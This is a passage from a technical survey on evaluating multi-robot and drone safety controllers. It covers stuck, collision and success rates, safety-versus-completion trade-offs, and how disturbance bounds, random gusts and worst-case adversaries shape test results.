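| Arrives at 25 s, then drifts about 30 cm from its goal in the wind | Depends on the rule for arrival | Not stuck while it drifts faster than 5 cm/s | Not stuck while it drifts faster than 5 cm/s | Stuck |
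| Flies steadily towards its goal at 7 cm/s and is 1 m short at 60 s | Stuck | Not stuck | Not stuck | Not stuck |

Waiting is often the right decision, but any rule applied during the episode may misclassify it as failure. Dergachev and Yakovlev describe an agent that stops to let others finish a manoeuvre and then sets off again. Even at full speed, its average speed over 250 steps stays below the threshold for the first two steps after it restarts, which is long enough to trigger a false alarm. They prevent this by having agents report the top speed during such manoeuvres. Frequent alarms also don't mean that runs are failing. On a map with three narrow gaps, 40 agents called for coordinated planning 11 times per run on average, yet 99% of the runs succeeded.

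A rule that detects stuck robots by their low speed misses those that keep circling. Fan and colleagues noticed that a robot under their learned policy might wander around its goal even when close to it. They solved this by handing control to a simple conventional controller whenever the goal is nearer than the nearest obstacle. Averaging speed over the team makes a speed rule miss even more. Dergachev and Yakovlev end a run early if the mean speed of all agents over 1,000 steps falls below 0.0001 cells per step. With 40 agents, a single one circling at the top speed of 0.1 keeps the mean at 0.0025, well above that threshold, even if the other 39 have stopped for good.

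In wind, a controller's score can depend on how arrival is defined. In Hao's test, the episode ends as soon as the arm comes within 3 cm of the goal, so nothing can push it away afterwards. Wang, Luo and colleagues formally require all robots to be at their goals at the same moment, and Dergachev and Yakovlev require each agent to reach its goal and never leave. In still air, a good controller may score the same under all three definitions. In gusts, a drone that touches its goal once and then drifts away succeeds only under Hao's definition. If a drone has to hover over a spot, a better criterion is whether it stays within a stated distance for a stated time, such as 10 cm for 5 seconds.

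A test with a short time limit counts slow agents as stuck. The eight drones start in a square 4 m wide, so no goal is more than 5.7 m away. In still air, a drone that accelerates at 1 m/s² for half of that distance and brakes for the other half needs 4.8 seconds. A limit of 60 seconds leaves ample time for detours and waiting, but with a limit of 10 seconds the test would mostly measure speed. To check whether the limit matters, a tester can run the unfinished episodes for twice as long and count how many more drones arrive.

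The time limit is still the best basis for the overall stuck rate, because it puts every agent that doesn't collide in exactly one group. The speed and progress rules can then divide the stuck agents into those that stand still, those that circle and those that are late.

### NeHMO: few collisions, but unfinished tasks

The tests of NeHMO, the planner for robot arms introduced in the first section, show how much information the stuck rate can add to the success and collision rates. Chen and colleagues simulated six-joint UR5 arms in a shared workspace. A trial succeeds if all arms reach their goals without a collision, and counts as a collision if any two arms touch at any time. Both rates are therefore per trial, and the share of trials with neither outcome is 100% minus their sum.

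The test with the two UR5 arms, placed 0.6 m apart, used 100 scenarios with random starts and goals. The paper does not give the number of scenarios for the other tests. The comparison methods include CHOMP, which plans the motions of all arms together, and a naive planner that moves each arm towards its goal and ignores the others.

| Arms | Planner | Success | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
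| Two UR5 | NeHMO | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| Two UR5 | Earlier reinforcement-learning policy | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| Two UR5 | CHOMP | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Two UR5 | Naive | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Three UR5 | NeHMO | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| Three UR5 | CHOMP | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| Three UR5 | Naive | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Five UR5 | NeHMO | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| Five UR5 | CHOMP | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| Five UR5 | Naive | 38% | 62% | 0% |
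| UR5 and Kinova | NeHMO on both | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| UR5 and Kinova | NeHMO on UR5, naive on Kinova | 47% | 39% | 14% |
| UR5 and Kinova | Naive on both | 0% | 100% | 0% |

NeHMO has the highest success rate and the lowest collision rate in every group, although some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. As the workspace fills up, from two arms to five, its collision rate rises by 6 percentage points, and the share of trials in which it neither reaches the goal nor collides rises by 20. With five arms, about three quarters of its failures involve no collision, while all of CHOMP's failures are collisions.

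Chen and colleagues attribute the unfinished trials to cautious planning. NeHMO plans for the most harmful moves every other arm could make, even when that arm also runs NeHMO. Each 0.1-second plan must leave its own arm able to avoid a collision for another 0.3 seconds. When two goals are close together, the final pose may fail this condition because the neighbouring arm could cause a collision too quickly to avoid. The arm then stops short of its goal and waits, even though its neighbour never makes the harmful move. With more arms, more of these conditions must be met at once, which fits the increase from 6% to 26%.

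The caution also makes the paths of successful trials about 27% longer than CHOMP's. Chen and colleagues propose speeding up the computation so that each plan has to cover less time, and modelling what the other arms intend instead of assuming a hostile neighbour, but they have not tested either change. Worst-case reasoning cannot be the only cause of unfinished trials, since the earlier reinforcement-learning policy does not use it and still left 8% of its trials unfinished.

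The tests with a Kinova arm used only starts and goals for which straight motion leads to a collision, which explains the naive pair's 100% collision rate. When the Kinova ignored its partner, NeHMO's collision rate rose from 6% to 39%, its success rate fell by almost the same amount, and its stuck rate barely changed. Part of the 39% may be unavoidable, because the Kinova sometimes hits the UR5's fixed base.

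The quality of the learned value function matters as much as how cautious the planner is. In the two-arm test, the same planner with a value network trained by an older method scored 66% and 34%, the same as the naive planner. A network that does not detect dangerous states places no useful restriction on the planner, so the arms neither pause nor avoid each other.

### A safety layer without a plan

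Experiments that add a safety layer to a fixed controller measure more directly how much the layer hinders agents from reaching their goals. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simple controller that steers each agent towards its goal. The safety layer requires the distance to each nearby agent or obstacle to exceed a safety radius plus the braking distance, and removes the part of a command that would violate this condition. The complete method adds a learned planner, which gives every agent a new waypoint every eight steps.

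They report the share of agents that stay safe throughout and the share that also reach their goals. The difference is the share that is safe but unfinished. Each cell below lists the percentages of unsafe, unfinished and successful agents, in that order.

| Task | Goal controller only | With safety layer | With layer and learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals in any order | 67.8 / 0.1 / 32.2 | 2.4 / 48.4 / 49.2 | 0.2 / 12.5 / 87.3 |
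| Reach assigned goals | 37.6 / 2.5 / 59.9 | 1.2 / 27.8 / 71.0 | 0.3 / 27.7 / 71.9 |
| Form an evenly spaced line | 66.7 / 0.2 / 33.1 | 3.1 / 48.7 / 48.2 | 0.3 / 14.0 / 85.8 |
| Reach assigned goals with bicycle-like steering | 39.0 / 1.8 / 59.2 | 2.8 / 42.5 / 54.7 | 1.4 / 33.9 / 64.7 |
| Drones, simplified physics | 25.6 / 34.4 / 40.0 | 0.4 / 56.7 / 42.9 | 0.2 / 6.1 / 93.7 |
| Drones, full physics | 25.8 / 0.0 / 74.2 | 1.4 / 3.7 / 94.9 | 0.1 / 0.7 / 99.2 |

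The layer alone keeps at least 96.9% of agents safe in every task, but in four of the six tasks, more than 40% of agents stay safe without reaching their goals. With bicycle-like steering, adding the layer lowers the success rate from 59.2% to 54.7%.

Two drones can get stuck when they meet head-on and each has its goal directly behind the other. The goal controller commands each drone to fly straight at its neighbour. Once a safety layer has removed the unsafe part of that command, no sideways motion is left, and both drones hover where they are. One of them has to leave the direct line for a while, but neither the goal controller nor the layer plans such a detour. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises safety filters that look only one step ahead for letting agents come too close before they react, which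 in dense scenes can lead to excessive caution, deadlocks or collisions.

The learned planner in Guo and colleagues' method supplies many of the missing detours. It cuts the unfinished share from 48.4% to 12.5% when agents may choose their goals, and from 56.7% to 6.1% for the simplified drones. When each agent has an assigned goal, about 28% remain unfinished with or without the planner.

Guo and colleagues write that agents under the layer alone often get stuck or take poor routes, but they did not measure these two problems separately. Training episodes lasted 128 steps in the plane and 256 for drones. If the tests used the same limits, some unfinished agents may have been on a detour when time ran out. The layer is also not responsible for every unfinished trip, since 34.4% of the simplified drones failed to finish even without it.

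A few agents still become unsafe despite the method's safety theorem. The theorem assumes continuous time and exact knowledge of the neighbours' states. It also assumes that an agent never has more active constraints than independent controls, of which an agent moving in a plane has two. A drone surrounded by three neighbours can violate that condition.

### Plotting safety against completion

Two controllers with similar success rates can fail in very different ways. Hao compared arm policies trained with and without a reward for keeping clear of the pillars, testing them at the pillar size used in training. With the reward, 94.3% of episodes succeeded without a collision, and nearly all failures were timeouts. Without it, 92.5% succeeded without a collision, 6.5% included a collision, and 1% timed out without one. This difference would matter a great deal to someone working next to the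 arm.

Guo and colleagues plot the share of agents that are safe on the horizontal axis and the share that succeed on the vertical axis. A successful agent must also be safe, so no point can lie above the diagonal. A point's distance from the right edge is the share of agents that are unsafe, and its vertical distance below the diagonal is the share that are safe but don't finish. A team that never moves is in the bottom right corner, and a perfect team is in the top right. In the first task of the table, the safety layer raises the safe share by 65 percentage points but the successful share by only 17. The learned planner then raises the successful share by another 38 points.

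One controller is clearly better than another if it is at least as good on both safety and success and better on one of them. NeHMO is clearly better than CHOMP in every test that includes both. On the bicycle task, the safety layer improves safety but reduces success, so the controller is not clearly better with or without it. The layer lowers the share of unsafe agents by 36.2 points and raises the share of unfinished ones by 40.7 points, so it is worth having if a collision is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unfinished trip.

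Most controllers also have a setting that makes them more or less cautious, and each value of it gives a different point. The line through these points is a trade-off curve, which So and colleagues also draw for LEAP-CBF. Suppose a tester runs the eight drones with four different safety margins and finds these rates per drone:

| Safety margin | Collision | Success | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 20% | 78% | 2% |
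| 10 cm | 8% | 88% | 4% |
| 20 cm | 3% | 85% | 12% |
| 40 cm | 1% | 60% | 39% |

A 10 cm margin is better than 0 cm whatever the operator's priorities, because it gives fewer collisions and more arrivals. Margins of 10, 20 and 40 cm are all reasonable choices. An operator who accepts a collision rate of up to 5% would pick 20 cm. Increasing the margin from 20 to 40 cm lowers the collision rate by 2 percentage points but raises the share of stuck drones by 27 points, so it is worthwhile only if a collision is at least 13.5 times as bad as a stuck drone.

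To compare two controllers fairly, a tester needs the curve of success rate against collision rate for each, or at least their success rates at the same collision rate. Otherwise, one may look safer only because its developers chose a more cautious setting. If the curves cross, which controller is better depends on how many collisions the operator accepts.

A controller that never moves also provides a useful minimum standard. In five-arm trials, the naive planner collides 62% of the time and succeeds 38% of the time. If it ran in a random 13% of trials and the arms stayed at rest in the others, the collision rate would fall to NeHMO's 8%, but the success rate would be only about 5%. NeHMO succeeds in 66% of trials at the same collision rate, so its low collision rate does not come simply from keeping the arms still.

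## What a disturbance bound limits

Collision, success and stuck rates mean little unless the reader knows how large the disturbances were allowed to be. In the test with eight drones, the wind can accelerate each drone by at most 0.5 m/s² at any instant. Another test could apply the same number to each axis, to the whole team or to the total over an episode, which would make it easier or much harder.

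### Limits at each instant, in total and on the rate of change

An instantaneous bound limits the size of the disturbance at every moment:

‖d(t)‖ ≤ d_max for all t

Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions*, use this bound and allow the disturbance to jump from one instant to the next. A total bound limits what accumulates over time. So and colleagues write it as

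A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ ℓ(d(s)) ds < D for all t

where D is the budget and ℓ measures the effort that the disturbance spends per second. With ℓ(d) = |d|, the integral adds up the disturbance's magnitude. With ℓ(d) = |d|², it measures energy.

For the drones, d is an acceleration, so the first version of A is a speed in m/s, the largest change in velocity that the wind can have caused so far. A budget of 0.5 m/s allows a push of 0.5 m/s² for a second or 5 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The energies of these two gusts are 0.25 and 2.5, so an energy budget that just allows the first rules out the second.

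A bound can also limit how fast the disturbance changes, as in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026). A program can then estimate the disturbance by comparing predicted with actual motion. If the disturbance changes by at most ω per second and the estimator has gain λ, the estimation error settles at no more than ω/λ, plus a term for errors in the model. With ω = 0.1 m/s³ and λ = 5 per second, ω/λ is 0.02 m/s², so the safety margin has to cover only a small part of a 0.5 m/s² wind. The drone still needs 0.5 m/s² of its own acceleration to cancel the wind. This approach does not suit every wind, because gusts typically have no well-defined rate of change, as Wang, Xiao and Zhang note.

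### The argument for a total budget

According to So and colleagues, an instantaneous bound lets an imagined opponent push at full strength forever. A controller built for that opponent has to leave enough room to withstand such a push, so it keeps too much distance and makes little progress when real disturbances are large but brief.

A drone is flying towards a wall at 1 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² when a gust pushes it forward at 5 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. The drone speeds up to 1.4 m/s, then stops after a total of 1.1 m, compared with 0.5 m in still air. An instantaneous bound that includes this gust must be at least 5 m/s², five times the drone's braking. That bound also allows the push to continue indefinitely, so the drone could hit the wall from any distance. A total budget of 0.5 m/s also includes the gust, but its worst case is a sudden jump in speed to 1.5 m/s, after which the drone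 stops within 1.13 m.

### Least effort to failure

The safety value in LEAP-CBF builds on this idea. For a starting state x₀ and a fixed fallback policy, such as "accelerate away from danger", So and colleagues define it as

J(x₀) = the least ∫₀ᵀ ℓ(d(t)) dt that causes a failure, where T is the time of the failure

J is zero in a collision and infinite if no disturbance can cause one.

For the drone and the wall, J has a simple formula. Let g be the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it (negative if the drone is moving away) and a the acceleration of the fallback. With ℓ(d) = |d| and no limit on the peak, the cheapest attack is one sharp push at the start, and

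J = √(2ag) − v

as long as the drone can still stop. A drone 2 m from the wall and approaching at 1 m/s has J = 1 m/s. A drone only 0.5 m from the wall but moving away at 1 m/s has J = 2 m/s. The closer drone is harder to crash, although a filter that looks only at distance would rank the two the other way round.

The basic safety theorem is that if J(x₀) is at least D, the fallback keeps the system safe against every disturbance whose total effort stays below D. This follows directly from the definition of J, because any disturbance that causes a failure must have a total effort of at least J(x₀), and therefore at least D.

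A team that always flies the fallback would never reach its goals, so the filter uses the task command while J is above D and the fallback otherwise. If a failure still happened, there would be a last moment before it when J equaled D, and the fallback would be in control from then on. The disturbance would have to have used at least D after that moment, which again exceeds the budget. The proof requires J to be finite and continuous.

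Under this filter, J may fall below D during a gust without a failure. Another version keeps J at or above the remaining budget, D − A(t), but it has to measure how much effort the disturbance has already used. The experiments by So and colleagues used the switching approach to avoid this measurement.

These theorems concern the exact J, not the learned estimate. To estimate J, So and colleagues train an adversary to make the fallback fail with as little effort as possible, then fit a network to the effort it uses. If the adversary misses the attack that needs the least effort, it uses more than J and the state looks safer than it is. With a true J of 0.8 m/s, an estimate of 1.2 m/s and a budget of 1 m/s, the filter would leave the task command in control when it should have switched to the fallback.

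A separate classifier predicts whether the adversary can cause a failure. Where it predicts that the adversary cannot, the estimate is set to a large fixed value. A state whose weakness the adversary never found may therefore receive the best possible score. Other errors can lower the estimate, for example because training discounts later costs. So and colleagues do not prove that the training converges, and they do not bound the error.

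### Why steady wind favours an instantaneous bound

Some disturbances act continuously. A steady wind of 0.5 m/s² adds up to 30 m/s over a 60-second episode and 60 m/s over two minutes, so a total budget has to grow with the length of the episode. A fixed budget can describe an endless run only if the disturbance eventually dies down. For this reason, *New Dualities in Linear Systems and Optimal Output Control under Bounded Disturbances* (2023) describes energy-bounded disturbances as "essentially decaying".

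A disturbance budget large enough for steady wind also allows unrealistically strong gusts. If the opponent uses 30 m/s in a single time step of 0.03 seconds, the resulting acceleration is 1,000 m/s². An energy budget, which limits the sum of the squared disturbances, allows less extreme gusts. Li, Kolmanovsky and Chen (2024) point out in *Data-Driven Predictive Control with Adaptive Disturbance Attenuation for Constrained Systems* that a limit of ε on each of J disturbance values implies a total energy of at most Jε². For 2,000 steps at 0.5 m/s², the total is 500, which still allows one step at about 22 m/s².

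Guarantees based on a total disturbance budget also weaken as the budget grows. Li, Kolmanovsky and Chen prove that their controller keeps the state inside an ellipsoid whose squared width grows with the energy budget. If a system starts at rest in a steady wind, an episode four times as long needs four times the budget, which doubles the width of the guaranteed region even if the wind never moves the system that far.

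The proof for the switching filter partly answers this objection, because only the effort spent since J last equalled D can cause a failure, so gusts separated by full recoveries do not share one budget. The instantaneous bound is still the natural choice for steady wind, and the total budget for isolated gusts. A tester who expects both can set both limits, for example by allowing a steady wind of up to 0.2 m/s² plus gusts of up to 5 m/s² at any instant and 0.5 m/s in total.

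### Comparing the bound with control authority

Control authority is the strength with which a controller can act on the system. A drone that moves at speed v, brakes at a and faces a constant forward push w stops within

v² / (2(a − w))

At 1 m/s with braking of 1 m/s², this gives:

| Forward push | Braking left | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 0.5 m |
| 0.25 m/s² | 0.75 m/s² | 0.67 m |
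| 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 1.0 m |
| 0.75 m/s² | 0.25 m/s² | 2.0 m |
| 0.9 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² | 5.0 m |
| 1 m/s² | 0 | Never stops |

Doubling the push from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s² adds 33 cm to the stopping distance, and doubling it again to 1 m/s² makes stopping impossible. A bound of 0.5 m/s² therefore has little effect on a drone that brakes at 5 m/s², but it can prevent one that brakes at 0.5 m/s² from stopping.

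Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions under High Relative Degree and Input Constraints*, build the stopping distance into the barrier function. They observe that earlier robust methods assume the controller has enough authority to counteract the disturbance, which is hard to ensure in practice. Without enough authority, a safety filter may find no command that meets its conditions. Fikri computes a reserve that is positive as long as some allowed command meets all the conditions. In simulations of a two-wheeled balancing robot with a torque limit of 1.18 N·m, the smallest reserve was 0.007 N·m. The robot stayed safe, but a slightly weaker motor might have left the filter with no such command.

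The ratio of a disturbance bound to a control limit is meaningful only if both have the same units. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) gives an example in which a disturbance on velocity is limited to 0.2 and a commanded acceleration to 0.5. Dividing 0.2 by 0.5 does not measure how much braking remains, because one limits velocity and the other acceleration. If the units are metres and seconds, a drone at rest needs 0.4 seconds to build up enough speed to cancel the drift, and it moves 4 cm in that time.

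### How the same number can mean different tests

The disturbances that a bound allows depend on how the tester measures a vector's length. *Robust Control using Control Lyapunov Function and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) limits the largest component, while Wang, Xiao and Zhang limit the Euclidean length. If each of two axes may reach 0.5 m/s², a diagonal push can reach √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 m/s². A drone flying diagonally at 1 m/s then needs 1.71 m to stop, instead of the 1.0 m it needs against a push of 0.5 m/s². In three dimensions, the diagonal push can reach 0.87 m/s².

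The limit may also apply to each agent or to the whole team. A joint limit of 0.5 m/s² on eight drones means

√(|d₁|² + |d₂|² + … + |d₈|²) ≤ 0.5

If the drones share it equally, each receives 0.5/√8, or about 0.18 m/s². The opponent can also spend all of it on one drone and leave the other seven in still air. For two drones that approach each other at 1 m/s each, the choice changes the gap they need to stop safely:

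| Limit of 0.5 m/s² | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| On each drone separately | 2.0 m |
| Joint, spent on these two drones in the worst way | 1.55 m |
| Joint, shared equally by all eight | 1.21 m |

Koulong and Pakniyat bound each agent's disturbance separately, and their margins allow for both agents in a pair experiencing the maximum disturbance at the same time. A fixed limit on the whole team's joint disturbance makes the test easier as the team grows. With 32 drones, an equal share is only 0.09 m/s². A method could therefore seem to scale well simply because each drone faces less wind.

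A disturbance bound stated per time step also depends on the length of the step. In the eight-drone simulation, wind of 0.5 m/s² changes a drone's velocity by 0.015 m/s in each 0.03-second step. If another tester copies the 0.015 m/s bound but uses 0.01-second steps, the wind triples to 1.5 m/s², and the drones can no longer brake against it.

Sometimes the disturbance level is a mixing weight rather than a physical size. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) disturb actions by mixing the trained policy with a random or hostile one. A level of 0.2 gives the other policy a weight of 20%. How much this disturbs a robot in a given state depends on what the two policies would do there.

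### Where disturbances enter

**Actuation.** The motors may not deliver the command exactly. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) lists slow actuators, delays, rounding, saturation and noise as causes. The eight-drone simulation limits the command and then adds the wind. If it added the wind first and limited the sum to 1 m/s², a network that outputs 1.5 m/s² of braking could cancel the wind entirely.

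A slow motor produces errors that are large but brief. Suppose a drone switches from full acceleration to full braking, and its motors respond with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. The error starts at 2 m/s², twice the drone's maximum acceleration, but adds up to only 0.2 m/s. If we bound the error at each instant, this lag would seem too large for any controller to handle. A limit on the accumulated error can easily allow for it, though each further reversal adds another 0.2 m/s.

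**Dynamics.** Wind, drag and model errors may change the motion in ways that the controls cannot cancel directly. In a car-following example from Wang, Xiao and Zhang, one disturbance acts on the follower's acceleration and another on the rate at which the gap changes. The brakes can cancel the first at once, but the second shrinks the gap before braking takes effect. Breeden and Panagou therefore set separate limits for disturbances that enter with the command and those that act on the state directly.

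**Sensing.** A safety filter that withstands every disturbance within the bound can still fail if its position estimate is wrong. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, explain that the robot may already be in a dangerous state when its estimate first triggers the filter. The estimation error also changes as new measurements arrive, so a margin that is sufficient now may be too small later. They treat unexpected measurements as a second bounded adversarial disturbance and enlarge the unsafe set when the estimate is uncertain. Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability at each instant, not for a whole run. If that probability is 99%, the chance of at least one failure during a run can be far above 1%.

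**Communication delay.** If drones learn their neighbours' positions by radio, the messages may be out of date. In *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Communication Delays*, Ballotta and Talak (2025) simulate random delays that grow with the number of neighbours. At their highest setting for simple point robots, a robot with nine neighbours has an average delay of 7.2 steps, or 0.22 seconds. A neighbour moving at 0.4 units per second covers almost 0.09 units in that time, which is nearly the 0.1-unit separation at which two robots collide.

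Without delays, the learned controller had no collisions in 100 test runs per setting, even with twice as many robots as in training. Delays made it much less safe, but adding a network that predicts the neighbours' current positions restored much of the lost safety. Delay in a robot's own motors is easier to correct than delay in information about its neighbours, because the robot has access to the commands it has already sent but not to its neighbours' recent commands.

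**Other agents.** Usevitch (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, studies agents that try to make the team unsafe and whose commands are limited only by their actuators. For the eight drones, that limit is 1 m/s², twice the limit for the wind. If a hostile drone accelerates head-on towards another that brakes at full strength, the closing speed never falls, so no gap is large enough for braking alone and the second drone has to dodge.

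### Why robustness to one disturbance need not carry over

A controller can correct a push because the next observation shows its effect, but an error in the observation misleads the correction. Suppose a drone holds its position by accelerating back at k times its measured offset, plus some damping. A steady wind that accelerates the drone at 0.5 m/s² displaces it by 0.5/k metres. Raising k from 1 to 4 per second squared makes the drone more robust to wind, cutting the displacement from 50 to 12.5 cm, but also more sensitive to sensor error. The false command caused by a 5 cm error rises from 0.05 to 0.2 m/s².

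Li, Mao and colleagues looked for such differences in 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They disturbed observations, actions or the environment. They applied the observation and action disturbances either to all agents at a level of 0.1 or to a single agent at 0.2. Policies that scored well under one kind of observation error tended to score well under others, but these scores were less predictive of performance under disturbed actions. Robustness to a weak disturbance of all agents was also a poor predictor of robustness to a strong disturbance of one.

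The training method may explain part of the pattern. The MADDPG algorithm, which adds noise to actions throughout training, was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations.

Li, Mao and colleagues call these kinds of robustness uncorrelated, a stronger claim than their statistics support. Their tests show that the correlations between groups are lower than those within groups, not that they are zero. They also measured total reward instead of collisions. The study is a good reason to test each kind of disturbance separately, but it does not show how often a drone team that is safe in wind would collide because of sensor errors.

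### What to state for a reproducible bound

Another team can repeat a test only if it can rebuild the set of allowed disturbances. The table lists the details needed to rebuild it and gives them for the eight drones.

| Detail | Eight-drone test |
|---|---|
| Disturbed quantity and its units | Acceleration, in m/s² |
| Point of entry | Added after the simulator limits the command |
| Size and how to measure it | At most 0.5, Euclidean length in the plane |
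| Agents covered | Each drone separately, all eight at once |
| Limit over time | At every instant, with no limit on the total |
| Rate of change | No limit; a new value every 0.03 s |
| Episode length | 60 s |
| Control authority | 1 m/s² in any direction |
| Sensing and communication | Exact and without delay |
| What the controller had in advance | Whether training included this wind, and whether the filter uses the 0.5 m/s² limit |

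For a total bound, the report also has to give the effort function ℓ and state whether the budget restarts within an episode. For random noise without a strict maximum, such as Gaussian sensor errors or the delays in Ballotta and Talak's simulations, the report should give the distribution and any cut-off. It must also describe which of the allowed disturbances the tester applied, because the bound doesn't specify this.

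## Random, persistent and worst-case disturbances

Two tests can both limit the acceleration from wind to 0.5 m/s² and still differ greatly in difficulty, because a steady push in one direction builds up speed, while random gusts mostly cancel out.

### Steady and random pushes under the same bound

Consider a drone at rest that can move along a line and does not correct its position. Control engineers call this model a double integrator, because acceleration adds up to velocity and velocity adds up to position. In 2 seconds, a steady push of 0.5 m/s² moves the drone by

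½ × 0.5 × 2² = 1.0 m

Now let the tester draw a new push every 0.05 seconds, uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s² and independently of all earlier draws. Two seconds contain 40 draws. A push d that lasts Δ seconds changes the velocity by d·Δ, and the drone keeps this change until the end. If the middle of push k lies s(k) seconds before the end, the final displacement is

x = Δ · [d(1)·s(1) + d(2)·s(2) + … + d(40)·s(40)]

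Its average is zero, because pushes to the left and right are equally likely. The variances of independent draws add up, and a uniform draw between −d_max and d_max has a variance of d_max²/3. The sum of all the s(k)², multiplied by Δ, is close to T³/3, where T is the total time. This gives

variance of x ≈ Δ · (d_max²/3) · (T³/3)

standard deviation of x ≈ d_max · √(Δ·T³) / 3 = 0.5 × √0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.105 m

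The typical displacement is therefore about a tenth of what the steady push causes, and fewer than one run in 200 ends more than 30 cm from the start.

In general, the steady push moves the drone 1.5·√(T/Δ) times as far as the random pushes typically do. This factor grows as the time step Δ shrinks. With a new draw every 0.005 seconds, the random pushes typically move the drone only 3.3 cm, a thirtieth as far as the steady push does. A developer who shortens the time step to make a simulation more accurate may therefore make the random wind almost harmless without noticing.

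The same difference appears in braking. A drone that brakes from 1 m/s at 1 m/s² needs 1.0 m to stop against the strongest steady push. If the disturbance is instead drawn at random every 0.05 seconds, the drone stops after about 0.5 m, give or take 4 cm, which is almost the same distance as in still air.

### Gusts that last

Real gusts last longer than a simulation step. Time-correlated noise imitates this by keeping each value close to the previous one. The simplest version holds each random draw for a while before replacing it:

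| Disturbance, at most 0.5 m/s² | Typical displacement after 2 s |
|---|---|
| New draw every 0.005 s | 3 cm |
| New draw every 0.05 s | 11 cm |
| New draw every 0.5 s | 33 cm |
| New draw every 1 s | 46 cm |
| One draw held for 2 s | 58 cm |
| Steady push at full strength | 100 cm |

In all the rows with random draws, the wind has the same distribution of strengths at any single moment. A histogram of wind speeds could not tell these tests apart, although one moves the drone 17 times as far as another. (For the longer holds, the table uses the exact sum, because the approximation needs many draws.)

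A smoother version mixes the old value with a fresh random one e(t) of the same spread:

d(t+Δ) = ρ·d(t) + √(1 − ρ²)·e(t), with ρ = exp(−Δ/τ)

The simulator clips any value beyond the bound. The correlation time τ sets how long a gust lasts. If the tester fixes τ in seconds, changing the time step hardly changes the difficulty of the test, so a report on correlated noise should state τ.

In a team, the gaps between drones also depend on whether the same wind acts on each drone. If neither of two drones corrects for the wind, an equal steady push moves both by 1.0 m and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Steady pushes of the same strength that drive them toward each other close the gap by 2.0 m in the same time. Independent random pushes, redrawn every 0.05 seconds, typically change it by 15 cm.

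A test with a hostile attacker can also be weaker when attacks are independent between time steps. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained delivery drones to keep apart when an attacker falsifies their satellite positions. At each one-second step, the attacker has an independent probability R of shifting every position coordinate by up to 60 m in the direction that looks most harmful. Over 100 simulated episodes, the robust policy had almost no near-collisions (approaches to within 100 m) up to R = 0.35, while a policy trained without attacks did so only up to about 0.25. At R = 0.95, the robust policy averaged roughly 5 near-collisions per episode and the other policy roughly 18.

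At R = 0.35, the chance that the next ten steps are all corrupted is only about 1 in 36,000, but a real attacker can keep corrupting the signal. In a drag-off attack, the false signal first matches the true one, then pulls the reported position away slowly enough to look like normal motion. Zongo and colleagues note that their model excludes such attacks and expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

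### How often, and whether at all

Random and worst-case tests answer different questions. For a fixed controller, let F(x₀, d) be 1 if an episode that starts in state x₀ under the disturbance sequence d contains a collision, and 0 otherwise. A random test estimates a frequency:

p = P[F(x₀, d) = 1], with x₀ and d drawn from stated distributions

A worst-case test looks for an example:

Is there an allowed start x₀ and a sequence d with ‖d(t)‖ ≤ d_max for all t such that F(x₀, d) = 1?

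When the uncorrected drone starts 0.9 m from a wall and the disturbance is redrawn at random every 0.05 seconds, it hits the wall within 2 seconds in fewer than one run in 100,000. A collision is still possible in the worst case, because a steady push toward the wall moves the drone 1.0 m in that time. Neither result can replace the other, since the first is the frequency of collisions under random disturbances and the second is whether any allowed disturbance can cause one.

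Estimating how often a rare failure occurs takes many simulations. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the warning systems in airliners, notes that a near-collision probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters to measure. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing dangerous encounters more often and then giving each one less weight in the estimate. If the tester draws a certain gust ten times as often as it occurs, each collision under that gust counts as a tenth of a collision.

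### The game between controller and disturbance

Control theorists treat the worst case as a game in which one player picks the commands and the other picks the disturbance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write it as the Isaacs equation:

V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of [ min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ] }

Here g(x) is the current safety margin, which is negative in a failure, and f is the law of motion. V(x) is the smallest margin reached from state x onwards under the best possible controller and the worst allowed disturbance. If V(x) is negative, no controller can guarantee safety from x.

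The order of max and min determines whether the control or the disturbance is chosen first. Suppose a drone is heading straight for a thin post. The controller can steer it 20 cm to the left or right, and a gust then shifts it 15 cm to the left or right. If the steering is chosen first, the worst-case gust pushes the drone back toward the post, and the drone passes 5 cm away. If the gust's direction is known beforehand, the controller steers the same way, and the drone passes 35 cm away.

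The Isaacs equation gives the disturbance the advantage of observing the controller's action, and the controller has to allow for that, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) describes. The continuous-time theory restricts the disturbance to non-anticipative strategies, which may depend on present and past commands but not on future ones. This convention is realistic for a hostile neighbour but cautious for ordinary wind, which does not react to commands.

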